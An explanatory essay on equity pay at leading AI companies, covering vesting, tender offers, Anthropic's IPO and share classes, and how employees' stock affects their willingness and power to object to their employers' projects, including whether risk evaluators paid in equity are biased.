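# Employee equity and the power of AI researchers and engineers to check their employers

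## How AI companies pay their staff, who owns them, and how employees can object

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on a fairly small number of researchers and engineers who are hard to hire and slow to replace. This gives these employees some leverage, meaning the ability to change an employer's decision by harming the company or threatening to, and some have tried to use it against projects they thought harmful. Many also own part of the company, because AI companies give staff much of their pay in stock. Whether owning stock affects an employee's willingness or ability to object depends on how much they have, what form it takes, and when they can sell it.

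### Salary, shares and options

AI researchers are usually paid partly in cash, as salary and any bonus, and partly in equity, which includes shares, options and similar rights whose worth depends on the company's value. Equity ties employees' wealth to the company's future, while salary they have already received is unaffected by what the employer does next.

A share is part ownership of a company. A restricted stock unit, the usual form of equity pay at large listed companies, is a promise to hand over a share on a set date if the holder still works there. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company fixes on the day of the grant. If that price is $20 and the share rises to $25, the holder can make $5 by using the option. If the share then falls by $1, or 4%, the holder loses a fifth of that gain, and below $20 the option yields nothing. Someone with options can therefore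 gain or lose much more from a small change in the company's value than a colleague with the same sum in shares. The difference shrinks for early employees, whose fixed price may be a few cents.

Employees usually receive equity gradually through vesting, the schedule by which granted equity becomes their own. Those who leave early forfeit whatever has not vested. A common schedule in the technology industry lasts four years. A quarter of the grant vests at the first anniversary, and the rest vests in equal monthly steps. An engineer who leaves after eighteen months therefore keeps three-eighths of the grant. Employers also make new grants, each with its own schedule, to people they want to keep, so those employees nearly always have some unvested stock.

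Employees who leave normally keep their vested stock, although OpenAI's exit contracts once put even that at risk. Under many plans, vested options lapse unless the employee pays the fixed price and any tax due within about ninety days of leaving. Below, a person's stake means all their equity in the employer, vested and unvested.

### Turning stock into money

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. When a Google DeepMind engineer's stock units vest, the engineer can sell the shares at the market price within days, except when the company bars staff from trading.

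Stock in a private company doesn't trade on a public market, so its owner can be rich on paper yet unable to put down a deposit on a house. Private companies address this with tender offers, arranged sales in which staff can sell shares to investors. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, such sales have become common among start-ups, especially where companies compete for AI talent.

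OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. More than 600 people took part, and 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Anthropic Enable $14 Billion Employee Liquidity Through Tender Offers*. By those figures, the average sale was at most $11 million, or a little over $8 million for the sellers who stayed under the limit. The figures are only a rough guide to pay, because the outlet is a minor one, the sums are sales rather than yearly pay, and recent recruits would have had little vested stock to sell. But reliable figures for an ordinary researcher's yearly grant are scarce, and the sale at least suggests that dozens of OpenAI employees held stakes of $30 million or more.

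In June 2026, Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and was preparing another tender offer. OpenAI has since bought $7 billion of shares from its staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Sarycheva's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*. The IPO has been delayed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the autumn an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). OpenAI's staff still hold private stock and depend on the company to arrange each chance to sell it.

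Early in 2026, Anthropic instead arranged for outside investors to buy between $5 billion and $6 billion of stock from current and former employees with at least a year's service, at a valuation of $350 billion. Value the Markets noted that many employees kept their shares in the hope of a better price. They got one on 18 November, when Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share. At that price, the roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the sale (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026) were worth about $1.1 trillion. The company's valuation had roughly tripled, but each share gained less because Anthropic had issued new shares in between.

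Insiders at a newly listed company usually accept a lock-up, an agreement to hold their shares for a set time. At Anthropic, however, employees, former employees and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The lock-up on the remaining shares, which belong to outside investors as well as staff, ends in stages over about a year, starting on 15 December. The largest of the early stages, about 1.7 billion shares, follows the company's annual results. In early December 2026, an Anthropic researcher can therefore sell shares less freely than a researcher at Google but more freely than one at OpenAI. The share price has also been volatile, falling about a fifth from $111.50 at the opening on the first day to $88.30 at the close on the second.

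There is no comparable evidence of how much equity Google DeepMind's employees hold, because they sell their shares individually on the open market rather than together in a staff sale.

### Who owns the companies, and who decides

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later grew a business underneath it. In October 2025 it reorganised that business as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) by Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board. That was 26% of the company at its $500 billion valuation. Aigazine, a small trade outlet, reported that Microsoft held 27%, the foundation 26%, employees 26%, investors who joined in 2025 15%, those who joined in 2024 4%, and early backers 1%. These figures add up to 99%, so at least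 one is slightly off. The employees' share is the least certain of the three large holdings because it has no official figure like the one Taylor gave for the foundation. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a quarter each for Microsoft, the foundation and employees.

The 26% figure predates March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation, according to investingLive (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, and OpenAI issued new shares for all of it, each earlier holder's fraction shrank by about a seventh, and 26% became roughly 22%.

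The foundation and the employees came out of the reorganisation with about the same fraction of OpenAI, but only the foundation controls it. "The nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit," Taylor wrote. Employees lack such control for reasons that apply to companies generally. A company can create classes of share with many votes, one vote or none. Options and unvested units carry no votes, since their holders do not yet own the shares. Even where employees do have votes, thousands of people with different opinions who together own a quarter of a company will not vote as a bloc, as a single owner would, unless somebody organises them. Shareholders also vote only on matters such as electing directors and approving mergers, while managers and the board choose which contracts to sign and which models to release.

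Anthropic separates voting power from financial ownership more thoroughly than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to any of the company's value. The seven co-founders hold this share through a joint company. The ordinary Class A shares can together never carry more than 49.9% of those votes, however many exist, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price and equal to a little under 2% of the company. This is consistent with Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), which reported in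 August that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned about 2%. The co-founders therefore hold a majority of the general vote with roughly an eighth of the stock. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors.

Anthropic's other employees have their own class of shares, Class E, which carry votes on certain limited matters and have no monetary value. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. This is more formal power than most workforces have, but on Mowshowitz's reading staff share it with the founders, so it would be of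 little use in a dispute with them. Alphabet's employees have less formal power because the company grants them shares with no votes.

### Exit and voice

Staff who cannot outvote their employer have to put pressure on it in other ways. The economist Albert Hirschman divided these into exit, which means leaving an organisation, and voice, which means trying to change it by speaking up.

Exit mostly means resignation, which can be silent or public and can involve one person or a whole team. The company loses skill and time, and a competitor may gain both. The person who leaves also gives up any say inside the company.

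Employees can voice objections in several ways. A petition requires little of each signatory and shows managers how many people care. Employees can also refuse to work on a particular project without resigning, and managers must then find someone else, drop the work or dismiss them. They can leak internal information to the press or the public, usually in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The law may treat some people who disclose information as whistleblowers, meaning insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger to authorities or the public. A strike, in which employees stop work together without resigning, can halt a project but requires a great deal of organisation.

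Hirschman was interested in how exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, and a threat to resign combines the two. Yet if leaving is very easy, the people who care most may go first, leaving behind those least inclined to complain. Unvested stock makes leaving harder, so it might keep critics at the company or discourage them from speaking up.

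### Three ways a stake can act on an objector

The forfeiture cost is the unvested equity and future grants that a person loses by quitting or being fired. Price exposure is the loss on equity they already hold if an objection lowers the company's value. Both discourage objection. The financial cushion is wealth they have already earned, which makes objecting easier because they can afford to quit or speak out.

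In a hypothetical case, a researcher holds $2 million of vested stock and $3 million unvested. An executive at the same company holds $30 billion, about the value OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave for his own stake in court, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Staff object to a project, the company cancels it, and the company's value falls by 1%. The researcher's stock loses $50,000 in value, and the executive's loses $300 million. But if the company fires the researcher for objecting, the researcher loses the $3 million of unvested stock, 60 times the loss from the fall in price.

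The gap widens once chance comes in. Let *p* be the probability that objecting gets the researcher fired, and *q* the amount by which this one person's objection raises the probability of cancellation. The expected loss is then roughly

*p* × $3,000,000 + *q* × $50,000.

With *p* at 10% and *q* at 5%, the first term is $300,000 and the second $2,500. Even if the objection were certain to succeed (*q* = 1), the forfeiture term would still be larger if the risk of dismissal were above one in sixty. For a single signature on a long petition, *q* is close to zero, so the price effect has almost no weight in the signatory's own calculation.

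The 1% is an assumption, and some objections could do far more damage. Still, the company would have to lose 60% of its value before the researcher lost as much from the fall in price as from being dismissed. Ordinary trading can also move the price by much more than 1%. A fall like the one in Anthropic's shares over their first two days would reduce a $5 million stake by about $1 million.

A new employer can make up for some or all of the stock a dismissed researcher forfeits. If the researcher forfeits $3 million of stock and a rival company offers $2 million of new stock to replace it, the net loss is $1 million. A researcher in great demand may lose nothing. This calculation leaves out legal bills, reputation and the loss of interesting work.

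The executive's position differs from the researcher's in kind as well as in size. If the $30 billion has vested, the executive keeps all of it even if dismissed. The executive can also cancel the project, so *q* is near 1 and the executive's own decision determines whether the whole $300 million is lost. This creates a conflict of interest over whether the project should go ahead at all, because the executive's duty or judgement may conflict with their financial interest. The researcher has a weaker form of the same conflict but a much stronger reason to keep quiet about whatever they conclude. Losing $300 million would not change the executive's way of life, while $3 million could buy the researcher a house and several years without paid work.

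Whether an employee's equity has vested and can be sold matters as much as its total value. A new recruit with $5 million in unvested equity has the most to lose from being fired and nothing from the employer to fall back on. A long-serving colleague with $5 million in vested equity would lose only future grants. At Google, that colleague could have the cash within days of deciding to sell, but at OpenAI they might have to wait for the next tender offer.

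## The view that scarce staff with small stakes can restrain their employers

Some writers think AI researchers have unusual power to resist their employers, even though founders and investors own far more of the company and control its decisions. They argue that companies cannot easily replace researchers, who can therefore do real damage by leaving or refusing work. On this view, researchers also own so little of the company that they would lose almost no money if a project were cancelled.

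### What gives AI staff bargaining power

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) makes the fullest case that scarcity gives AI researchers power. It opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, who advised researchers to avoid companies whose aims they disliked. Hassabis said there were too few researchers to meet demand, and so "researchers individually have a lot of power".

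Belfield used a list of five factors from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis. They argue that one side's bargaining power depends on how much a failure to agree would hurt the other, and on how well the first side could withstand that failure. Belfield judged that four of the five factors favoured AI staff.

| Factor | Belfield's reading in 2020 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Favours staff. Online services need constant upkeep, and companies that serve consumers fear bad publicity. | Little change |
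| Structure of bargaining | Favours employers. Few staff belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements keep people quiet even after they leave. | Little change, unless outside groups offer legal or financial help, or governments strengthen unions |
| Production technology | Favours staff. The work needs rare skills, and a skeleton crew cannot do it. | Little change, unless companies turn from research to more routine work |
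| Labour market | Favours staff. Demand exceeds supply. | Uncertain. Universities will train more people, but demand may grow as fast. |
| Commitment to collective action | Favours staff. Several well-known people have resigned in protest. | Uncertain. Newcomers may not share the culture of a small field where everyone attended the same conferences. |

The labour market has since moved in favour of staff, at least for the most sought-after. In 2020, estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so Belfield used pay as the sign of scarcity, citing packages of $300,000 to $500,000 for people with little experience. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary that a venture capitalist wrote soon after Donald Trump's second inauguration, put packages for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. It also reported an accomplished technologist's earlier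 estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model, though the number had since grown. By May 2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely was writing of billion-dollar packages in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. These figures describe different groups, so they do not measure a rise in pay for the same job, but they show how much companies will spend to get the few people they want most.

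The other factors have changed less evenly. Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted in 2026 to unionise, which Lovely called a first for a leading AI company. The vote slightly improves the one factor Belfield scored against staff. The product factor has weakened at Anthropic. Liu and Lü (2026), in *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*, reported an estimate that 75% to 85% of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, which other firms use to build its models into their own software. By Belfield's reasoning, a company that sells mainly to businesses has less to fear from public anger than one that sells to consumers.

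Commitment is the hardest factor to judge. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, repeated the argument that scarce AI workers can shape what their companies build, but noted that their resistance seemed to have lessened in recent years. The DeepMind vote and several open letters came after the paper. Still, if Reis was right, researchers protested less while companies were bidding more for them, which scarcity alone cannot explain.

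### Experts and veto players

Researchers can also influence a decision without threatening to leave. Belfield described them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised knowledge of a subject, shared beliefs about how it works and a common policy aim. Nuclear scientists and strategists were one such community, and they helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Such experts have most influence when an issue is prominent but poorly understood, when they can reach the people in charge and when they get involved early, while the questions are still technical. It also helps if the field has good data and the experts are more credible and more united than their opponents.

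Belfield thought that these conditions largely held for AI in 2020, but expected the experts' influence to shrink as the subject became less new and more political. Fifty researchers used such influence in 2018 when they announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST, which they suspected of working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not develop such weapons. The signatories were academics elsewhere, so KAIST could not dismiss them, and they had no stock in it to lose. Company researchers have the same expertise, but their employers can dismiss them and they may have stock to lose.

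In an appendix, Belfield treated employees as a "veto player", a political science term for anyone whose agreement a change requires. Here the change was a move by leading American AI organisations into research on autonomous weapons, which few of them were then doing. The government and some managers wanted this, and those managers seem to have believed that only government and management had to agree. If the researchers' consent was also needed, they could block the change by withholding it. A veto is stronger when there are more veto players, when they want very different things and when each group is united. Belfield found that staff and management were far apart, but that staff disagreed among themselves about military work.

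The comparison has two weaknesses. Employees have a veto only if managers cannot give the work to someone else, and a veto can only preserve the status quo. By May 2026, according to Lovely, Google, OpenAI and several other companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI in classified work for any lawful purpose. Staff who object to those agreements need management's consent to reverse them.

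### Who gains from a harmful project

Belfield's factors concern what staff can do to a company, but ownership may also affect what they want the company to do. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) observed in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* that managers have to show investors a profit or the promise of one. When somebody reports that a profitable product is doing harm, managers may have to choose between their obligation to shareholders and the ethical standards of the field. Many executives also own large amounts of stock whose value depends on that choice.

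An ordinary researcher gains much less. A 1% rise in the company's value is worth as much to each of them as a 1% fall would cost: $50,000 on a $5 million stake, $300 million on $30 billion. Let *m* be the amount of money a person would give up to stop the project, *S* their stake and *g* the proportion by which the project raises the company's value. Leaving aside any risk to their job, they will want it cancelled if

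*m* > *g* × *S*.

The researcher has to care about the harm enough to give up $50,000. Some people would, and very few would give up $300 million.

The harm may also trouble the people who do the work more than it troubles investors. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that AI workers gave three kinds of reasons why they should have a say in how companies use the technology: it affects them directly, they made it, or they know better than others how it behaves. Engineers who objected to military and police contracts mostly gave the second. Someone who wrote part of a targeting system may feel responsible for what it hits, even if they own few shares, while an investor may not know the system exists.

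The Brookings commentary drew a similar contrast. Its author thought that staff hear more criticism than their leaders do, change their minds more easily and have less reason to maximise the value of the stock "at all costs". This judgement was based on the author's own experience as an investor and private conversations with staff and executives, not on measurement.

The argument works best for projects that are small relative to the company. If a new flagship model would raise the company's value by half, the researcher's $5 million stake would grow by $2.5 million, and far fewer people would give that up. The condition also covers only people's preferences, and they may not be willing to risk their unvested stock to voice them.

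### When a company gives way

Lovely thought it a mistake to rely on executives' consciences and wanted to "make capitulation cost more than resistance". The capitulation in question was to the government, but the same reasoning applies to any project that staff oppose. A company concerned only with money will drop the project if

*n* × *c* + *D* + *R* > *V*.

*n* is the number of people the company expects to leave because of the project, and *c* is the cost of each departure, including any work it delays. *D* is the cost of delay when people stay but refuse to work, *R* is the cost to the company's reputation, and *V* is the profit from the project and from any later business it brings.

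Suppose the project is worth $450 million, and replacing an ordinary engineer costs $1 million in recruitment and lost time. Leaving *D* and *R* aside, more than 450 engineers would have to resign before the company would save money by giving way. But suppose the company is also training a model expected to earn it $100 million a month, and losing any one of a few key researchers would delay the model by a month. Each of those departures would cost $100 million, so five would be enough. If the dispute also did $100 million of damage to the company's reputation, four would be enough.

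Managers will discount threats they do not fully believe. If they think each researcher is as likely to stay as to go, ten will have to threaten to resign, again leaving reputation aside. But losses can rise faster than the number of people leaving. A team of ten might manage without two of its members but be unable to finish the model without five.

By the same calculation, it would take more than 500 key departures to outweigh a project worth $50 billion. That is more than five times the 100 people who, according to a technologist quoted by Brookings, could build a leading model. If all 100 left, the damage would surely be much greater than $100 million each, so a mass walkout might still succeed. Short of that, staff have little hope of stopping a company's main business. Lovely expected them to influence Pentagon contracts but not to turn their employers away from automating AI research.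 Brookings doubted that any single employee could stop the release of a risky model, because leaders control the large budgets that training requires. The case is weaker for large projects because the company has more reason to resist and each employee's stock could rise more.

The size of the concession may also explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) complained that Belfield relied on a handful of well-known examples and did not convincingly explain this difference. They drew on the labour organiser Jane McAlevey's rule that "high concession costs require high power." A vocal minority of janitors could win a cheap concession, while nurses who wanted hospitals to pay for more staff might have to strike. When 2,843 technology workers pledged in December 2016 not to help build a register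 of Muslims in the United States, many large companies made similar promises. The companies probably gave up little by doing so, because the register was still only a political proposal.

Boag and colleagues also classified 150 collective actions by technology workers over ethical issues. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and 11 were protest strikes. A letter may embarrass a company, which adds to *R*, but it does not by itself stop anyone from working.

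The DeepMind staff who voted to unionise were considering a more costly action, a "research strike". They would stop work that could greatly improve products such as Google's Gemini models, but carry on with minor updates so that managers would not notice who was taking part. This would increase *D* while lowering each person's risk of dismissal. But the strike could affect a decision only if the strikers let Google know it was happening.

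Small groups of staff have sometimes won concessions even though their employer could replace them. Early in 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed such measures to compete for parts of a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that a senior executive heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature. The feature was not very difficult to build, and Google could easily have found other engineers to do it, so *c* in the inequality was low. But the nine were influential, and current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal had helped set off the larger protests against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing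 drone footage. Fear of wider unrest may therefore have mattered more than the loss of nine people's work. Postponement also conceded little, since Google could still build the feature later.

Alphabet's share price gives some idea of how investors value the most prominent researchers. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Kim (2026), in *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*, reported that Alphabet lost $225 billion in market value in one day. If the two departures caused the whole loss, it came to more than $110 billion for each researcher, which is more than almost any contract is worth.

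But the fall is a poor measure of *c*. Morningstar's *Alphabet*, a note by the investment research firm, left its estimate of the shares' value unchanged. Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent* said such exits are often more of an embarrassment than a practical problem. Investors may have worried less about losing two people than about what their choice of new employer implied for Google's place in the AI race. Someone who resigned over a weapons contract would not send the same signal, and nothing in these reports suggests that Jumper or Shazeer left in protest. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% in August, when the veteran engineer Jeff Dean and several colleagues left to start a company. But Liu and Lü reported that Google announced on the same day that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of DeepMind, so it is impossible to say how much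 of the fall the departures caused.

The price Google paid to hire Shazeer in 2024 is more useful. Kim put it at about $2.7 billion, although the deal also brought in colleagues and technology from Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI. Even if only a tenth of that was for Shazeer, Google paid $270 million for him, well above the $100 million in the example, though very few researchers are worth that much to an employer.

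### The staff with the most leverage tend to hold the most stock

The weak point in this view is that companies reward scarcity with equity, so scarce staff do not necessarily have small stakes. The pay figures that Belfield took as a sign of bargaining power included stock, and a researcher with one of the packages that Lovely described could hold more stock than many executives elsewhere. Brookings conceded that in AI companies the line between worker and owner is "more of a gradient".

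One would expect this from the inequality. If a researcher's departure would cost the company $100 million, it makes sense for the company to spend many millions to prevent it. Stock that vests over several years suits this purpose because it makes the researcher less likely to leave, though no easier to replace.

Suppose ten key researchers dislike a project worth $150 million, each departure would cost the company $100 million, and each researcher has a 20% chance of resigning over it. The company's expected loss is $200 million, so it drops the project. It then makes large new equity grants, and the chance of resignation falls to 2%. For the next similar project, the expected loss is $20 million, so the company goes ahead. The researchers have lost most of their influence, even though they are as scarce as before.

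Something like this may have happened at DeepMind. Its founders worried about what Google would do with their technology and tried to break away in 2017, according to *New York Times* reporting that Lovely cited. Google raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the money helped keep them. DeepMind's researchers also had reason to want Google's computers.

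Scarcity partly undoes its own effect, because a rival that badly wants a researcher can replace the stock they would forfeit. Shazeer left Google about two years after the $2.7 billion deal. A researcher with an offer to replace their stock can afford to speak up as well as to leave. But the rival may be planning a similar project and offering another large grant that takes years to vest.

A large equity grant does not necessarily make a researcher an owner in the way a founder is. A $30 million stake is less than 0.004% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, and a project that raised the company's value by 1% would add $300,000 to it. Many people with $30 million could give up that gain on principle. For a researcher with $1 billion in stock, the same project would be worth $10 million, and the argument that staff own too little to be swayed begins to fail.

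If leverage and equity rise together, the scarcity of AI researchers is a poor guide to how far they will restrain their employers. The people who could do the most damage by leaving would often have the most unvested stock, while junior colleagues with less to lose would be easier to replace. Effective objections would tend to come from long-serving researchers whose stock had mostly vested and could be sold, or from large groups that included a few key people. Companies could also discourage dissent by making stock vest more slowly, without paying anyone more. An individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, one of the demands behind the DeepMind union vote, could help objectors more than higher pay would, because they could turn down a project without risking their stock.

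## The view that equity compromises staff, and the replies of staff who hold it

The argument that researchers own too little stock for it to sway them is weakest for the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release. One signature on a petition hardly affects a company's value, but a finding that a flagship model is dangerous could stop a release that investors are counting on. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short 2024 forum post, argued that companies should pay these people in cash, with no stock. Stock would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so evaluators who owned it would lose large sums by reporting a danger.

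Take again the researcher with $2 million of vested stock and $3 million unvested, and suppose this person now evaluates models for danger. Cancelling a flagship release would cut the company's value by 20%, and a warning from the evaluator would raise the chance of cancellation by 50 percentage points. The expected loss from the fall in price is

50% × 20% × $5,000,000 = $500,000.

If the warning also carries a 10% risk of dismissal, the expected forfeiture is $300,000. For the ordinary objector in the earlier example, the price effect came to only $2,500. An evaluator can therefore stand to lose more from a fall in the share price than from the risk of dismissal.

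### Biased judgement and deliberate silence

The post makes two claims. One is that equity biases judgement, so that an evaluator who owns stock tends to read unclear test results as reassuring, perhaps without noticing. The other is that equity gives an honest evaluator who has read the results correctly a reason to keep quiet.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that a model would do serious harm. A biased evaluator concludes that the chance is 3% and sincerely reports 3%. A frightened one concludes that it is 10% and reports 3% anyway. Managers receive the same report from both, but the remedies differ. An anonymous reporting channel would help the frightened evaluator, who knows there is something to report, but not the biased one. A second opinion from someone without stock would help correct the bias.

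Equity can also bias people who don't need to fear dismissal. Someone with $30 million of vested stock can afford to lose the job, but still has $30 million at stake when judging the company's conduct.

In a later comment, the post's author argued that bias is a particular danger in AI because nobody can measure the risks well, and when the evidence is unclear, even honourable people can talk themselves into the convenient conclusion. Research on corporate fraud has looked at stock options and whistleblowing, but it concerns whether employees keep quiet about wrongdoing, so the claim that equity biases their judgement remains largely untested.

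### Two Anthropic employees reply

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race to build it. The 2024 post's author asked him why he was comfortable taking equity, since he might one day conclude that further training or release of Claude was unsafe.

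Carlsmith conceded most of the point. He wrote that employees who influence the balance between safety and commercial success lose money when they choose safety, and that the conflict is greatest for leaders, who have the most stock and influence. He acknowledged that equity could bias his assessments and, even if he saw the facts clearly, give him interests that differed from the world's. Refusing it, he wrote, would solve much of the problem.

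He decided to accept it anyway, at least at first, partly because of how much he might give away. He also wanted security, the freedom to change career or fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to keep his financial commitments modest enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its stock fall. He also planned to sell or give up the equity if his role or his view of the risks changed. He acknowledged that the conflict would begin before any stock vested, because he would already stand to gain by staying.

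The weak point of this plan is that Carlsmith would have to decide when the conflict had become too serious, and he would make that decision while holding the stock.

Drake Thomas, who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, wrote that personal equity had little effect on their decisions. Thomas said that pledging half of it to charity had felt easy, and that it hardly ever came to mind when they argued inside Anthropic for steps that would cost the company money. Thomas also reasoned that someone strongly motivated by equity would have put more work than they did into reducing their tax bill. Thomas thought that social surroundings mattered far more, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could have ten times as much effect on a person's views as equity.

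Another commenter answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders could reasonably suspect such an effect, and admitted to other biases, such as attachment to a secure, high-status job and the appeal of having inside knowledge. But Thomas still believed that equity accounted for "a tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure.

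The commenter's rejoinder is much stronger against Thomas's claim not to be biased than against a claim not to have been silenced. People cannot observe their own biases directly, but they know whether they have raised an objection that would cost their employer money. Thomas reports having raised one, which is some evidence that equity need not silence people. But this is one person's account, and arguing for a modest expense is easier than recommending that the company abandon its main product.

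Thomas may well be right about social surroundings, but they depend partly on equity. An Anthropic employee's colleagues, and often friends, own the same stock and get richer when its price rises, so some of the pressure Thomas attributed to the social environment may come from other people's equity. Even if equity is the smaller influence, it may be easier to remove, because a company controls how it pays its employees but not who their friends are.

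### Savings and salaries

Carlsmith's wish for security is a partial defence of equity, since a financial cushion makes it easier to speak up. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, at Anthropic. If an engineer has $5 million in vested stock and the price halves, the remaining $2.5 million equals about six years of the top salary in that range, before tax. That engineer can risk dismissal more easily than a colleague who has received only a salary and spent most of it.

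Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), so much of their financial cushion is not yet available. Spending can also rise with wealth, so someone who owns millions in stock may still feel unable to leave because of a large mortgage. Carlsmith's plan to limit his commitments addresses this second problem, though it would do little about bias.

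Carlsmith also pointed out that cash creates a conflict, because people may keep quiet to protect a salary. But unvested stock can put much more money at risk. An engineer earning $400,000 a year who takes six months to find an equally good job loses $200,000. If that engineer also has $3 million of unvested stock, dismissal costs $3.2 million, unless the new employer makes up some of the loss.

Equity can also become worth more than anything a new employer would offer. A company fixes the number of shares when it makes a grant, so if the share price triples, the unvested shares triple in value too. Cash salaries rarely rise so far above the market rate. Staff paid in cash would therefore lose less if they were dismissed, and their pay would not depend on the share price.

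Whether replacing equity with cash makes employees freer to challenge their employer depends on how the company pays the cash. Matousek and Peterson reported in *Tesla Makes Cash, Not Stock, the Default for Many Employees' Compensation Awards* that Tesla was replacing its usual equity awards with cash grants as the default incentive to stay. A cash grant keeps its value if the share price falls, but if employees receive it only by staying, it discourages them from risking dismissal much as unvested stock does.

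### Stock pledged to charity

Giving the stock away might seem to remove the conflict. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company matches each pledged share with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer ones. Thomas said the match applies to up to half of the equity held by relatively early employees, and up to a quarter for later ones. Thomas's own pledge of half was legally binding. Canelakes cited an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion at $95 a share.

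A pledge reduces what the employee personally gains from a higher share price, but the match increases what charities gain. Let *S* be the employee's stake, *d* the fraction pledged and *m* the number of shares the company adds for each one. The employee keeps (1 − *d*) × *S*, and charities receive *d* × (1 + *m*) × *S*. The total that rises and falls with the share price is

(1 + *d* × *m*) × *S*.

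If an employee with a $4 million stake pledges half of it to charity under a three-for-one match, the employee keeps $2 million and charities are due $8 million. If the shares then fall by 10%, the employee loses $200,000 instead of $400,000, but the charities lose $800,000. An employee who cares about those charities as much as about their own wealth therefore has more reason to want a high share price than before the pledge.

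Thomas replied that the pledge had hardly changed their incentives, because colleagues with similar charitable aims held so much more stock that Thomas already had "99% as much" altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a fair defence of the pledge, but it also means that cash pay would not remove the conflict, since an employee with no stock could still want the share price to rise so that colleagues could give more away.

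Staff who plan to donate their equity would have no charitable reason to release a model they were sure would cause a catastrophe, because their donations would then be of no use. Staff with a selfish interest in the share price may lack this limit. But evaluators will rarely be sure. If the danger looks small, billions of dollars for global health could seem a good reason to release the model, and people might consider a charity's wealth without the shame they would feel about considering their own.

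It also matters how binding the pledge is. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Canelakes noted that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can change their minds until they give the shares away. A completed gift to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends where the money goes, ends the donor's ownership. If the fund promptly sells the shares, the charities no longer depend on the shares' value either.

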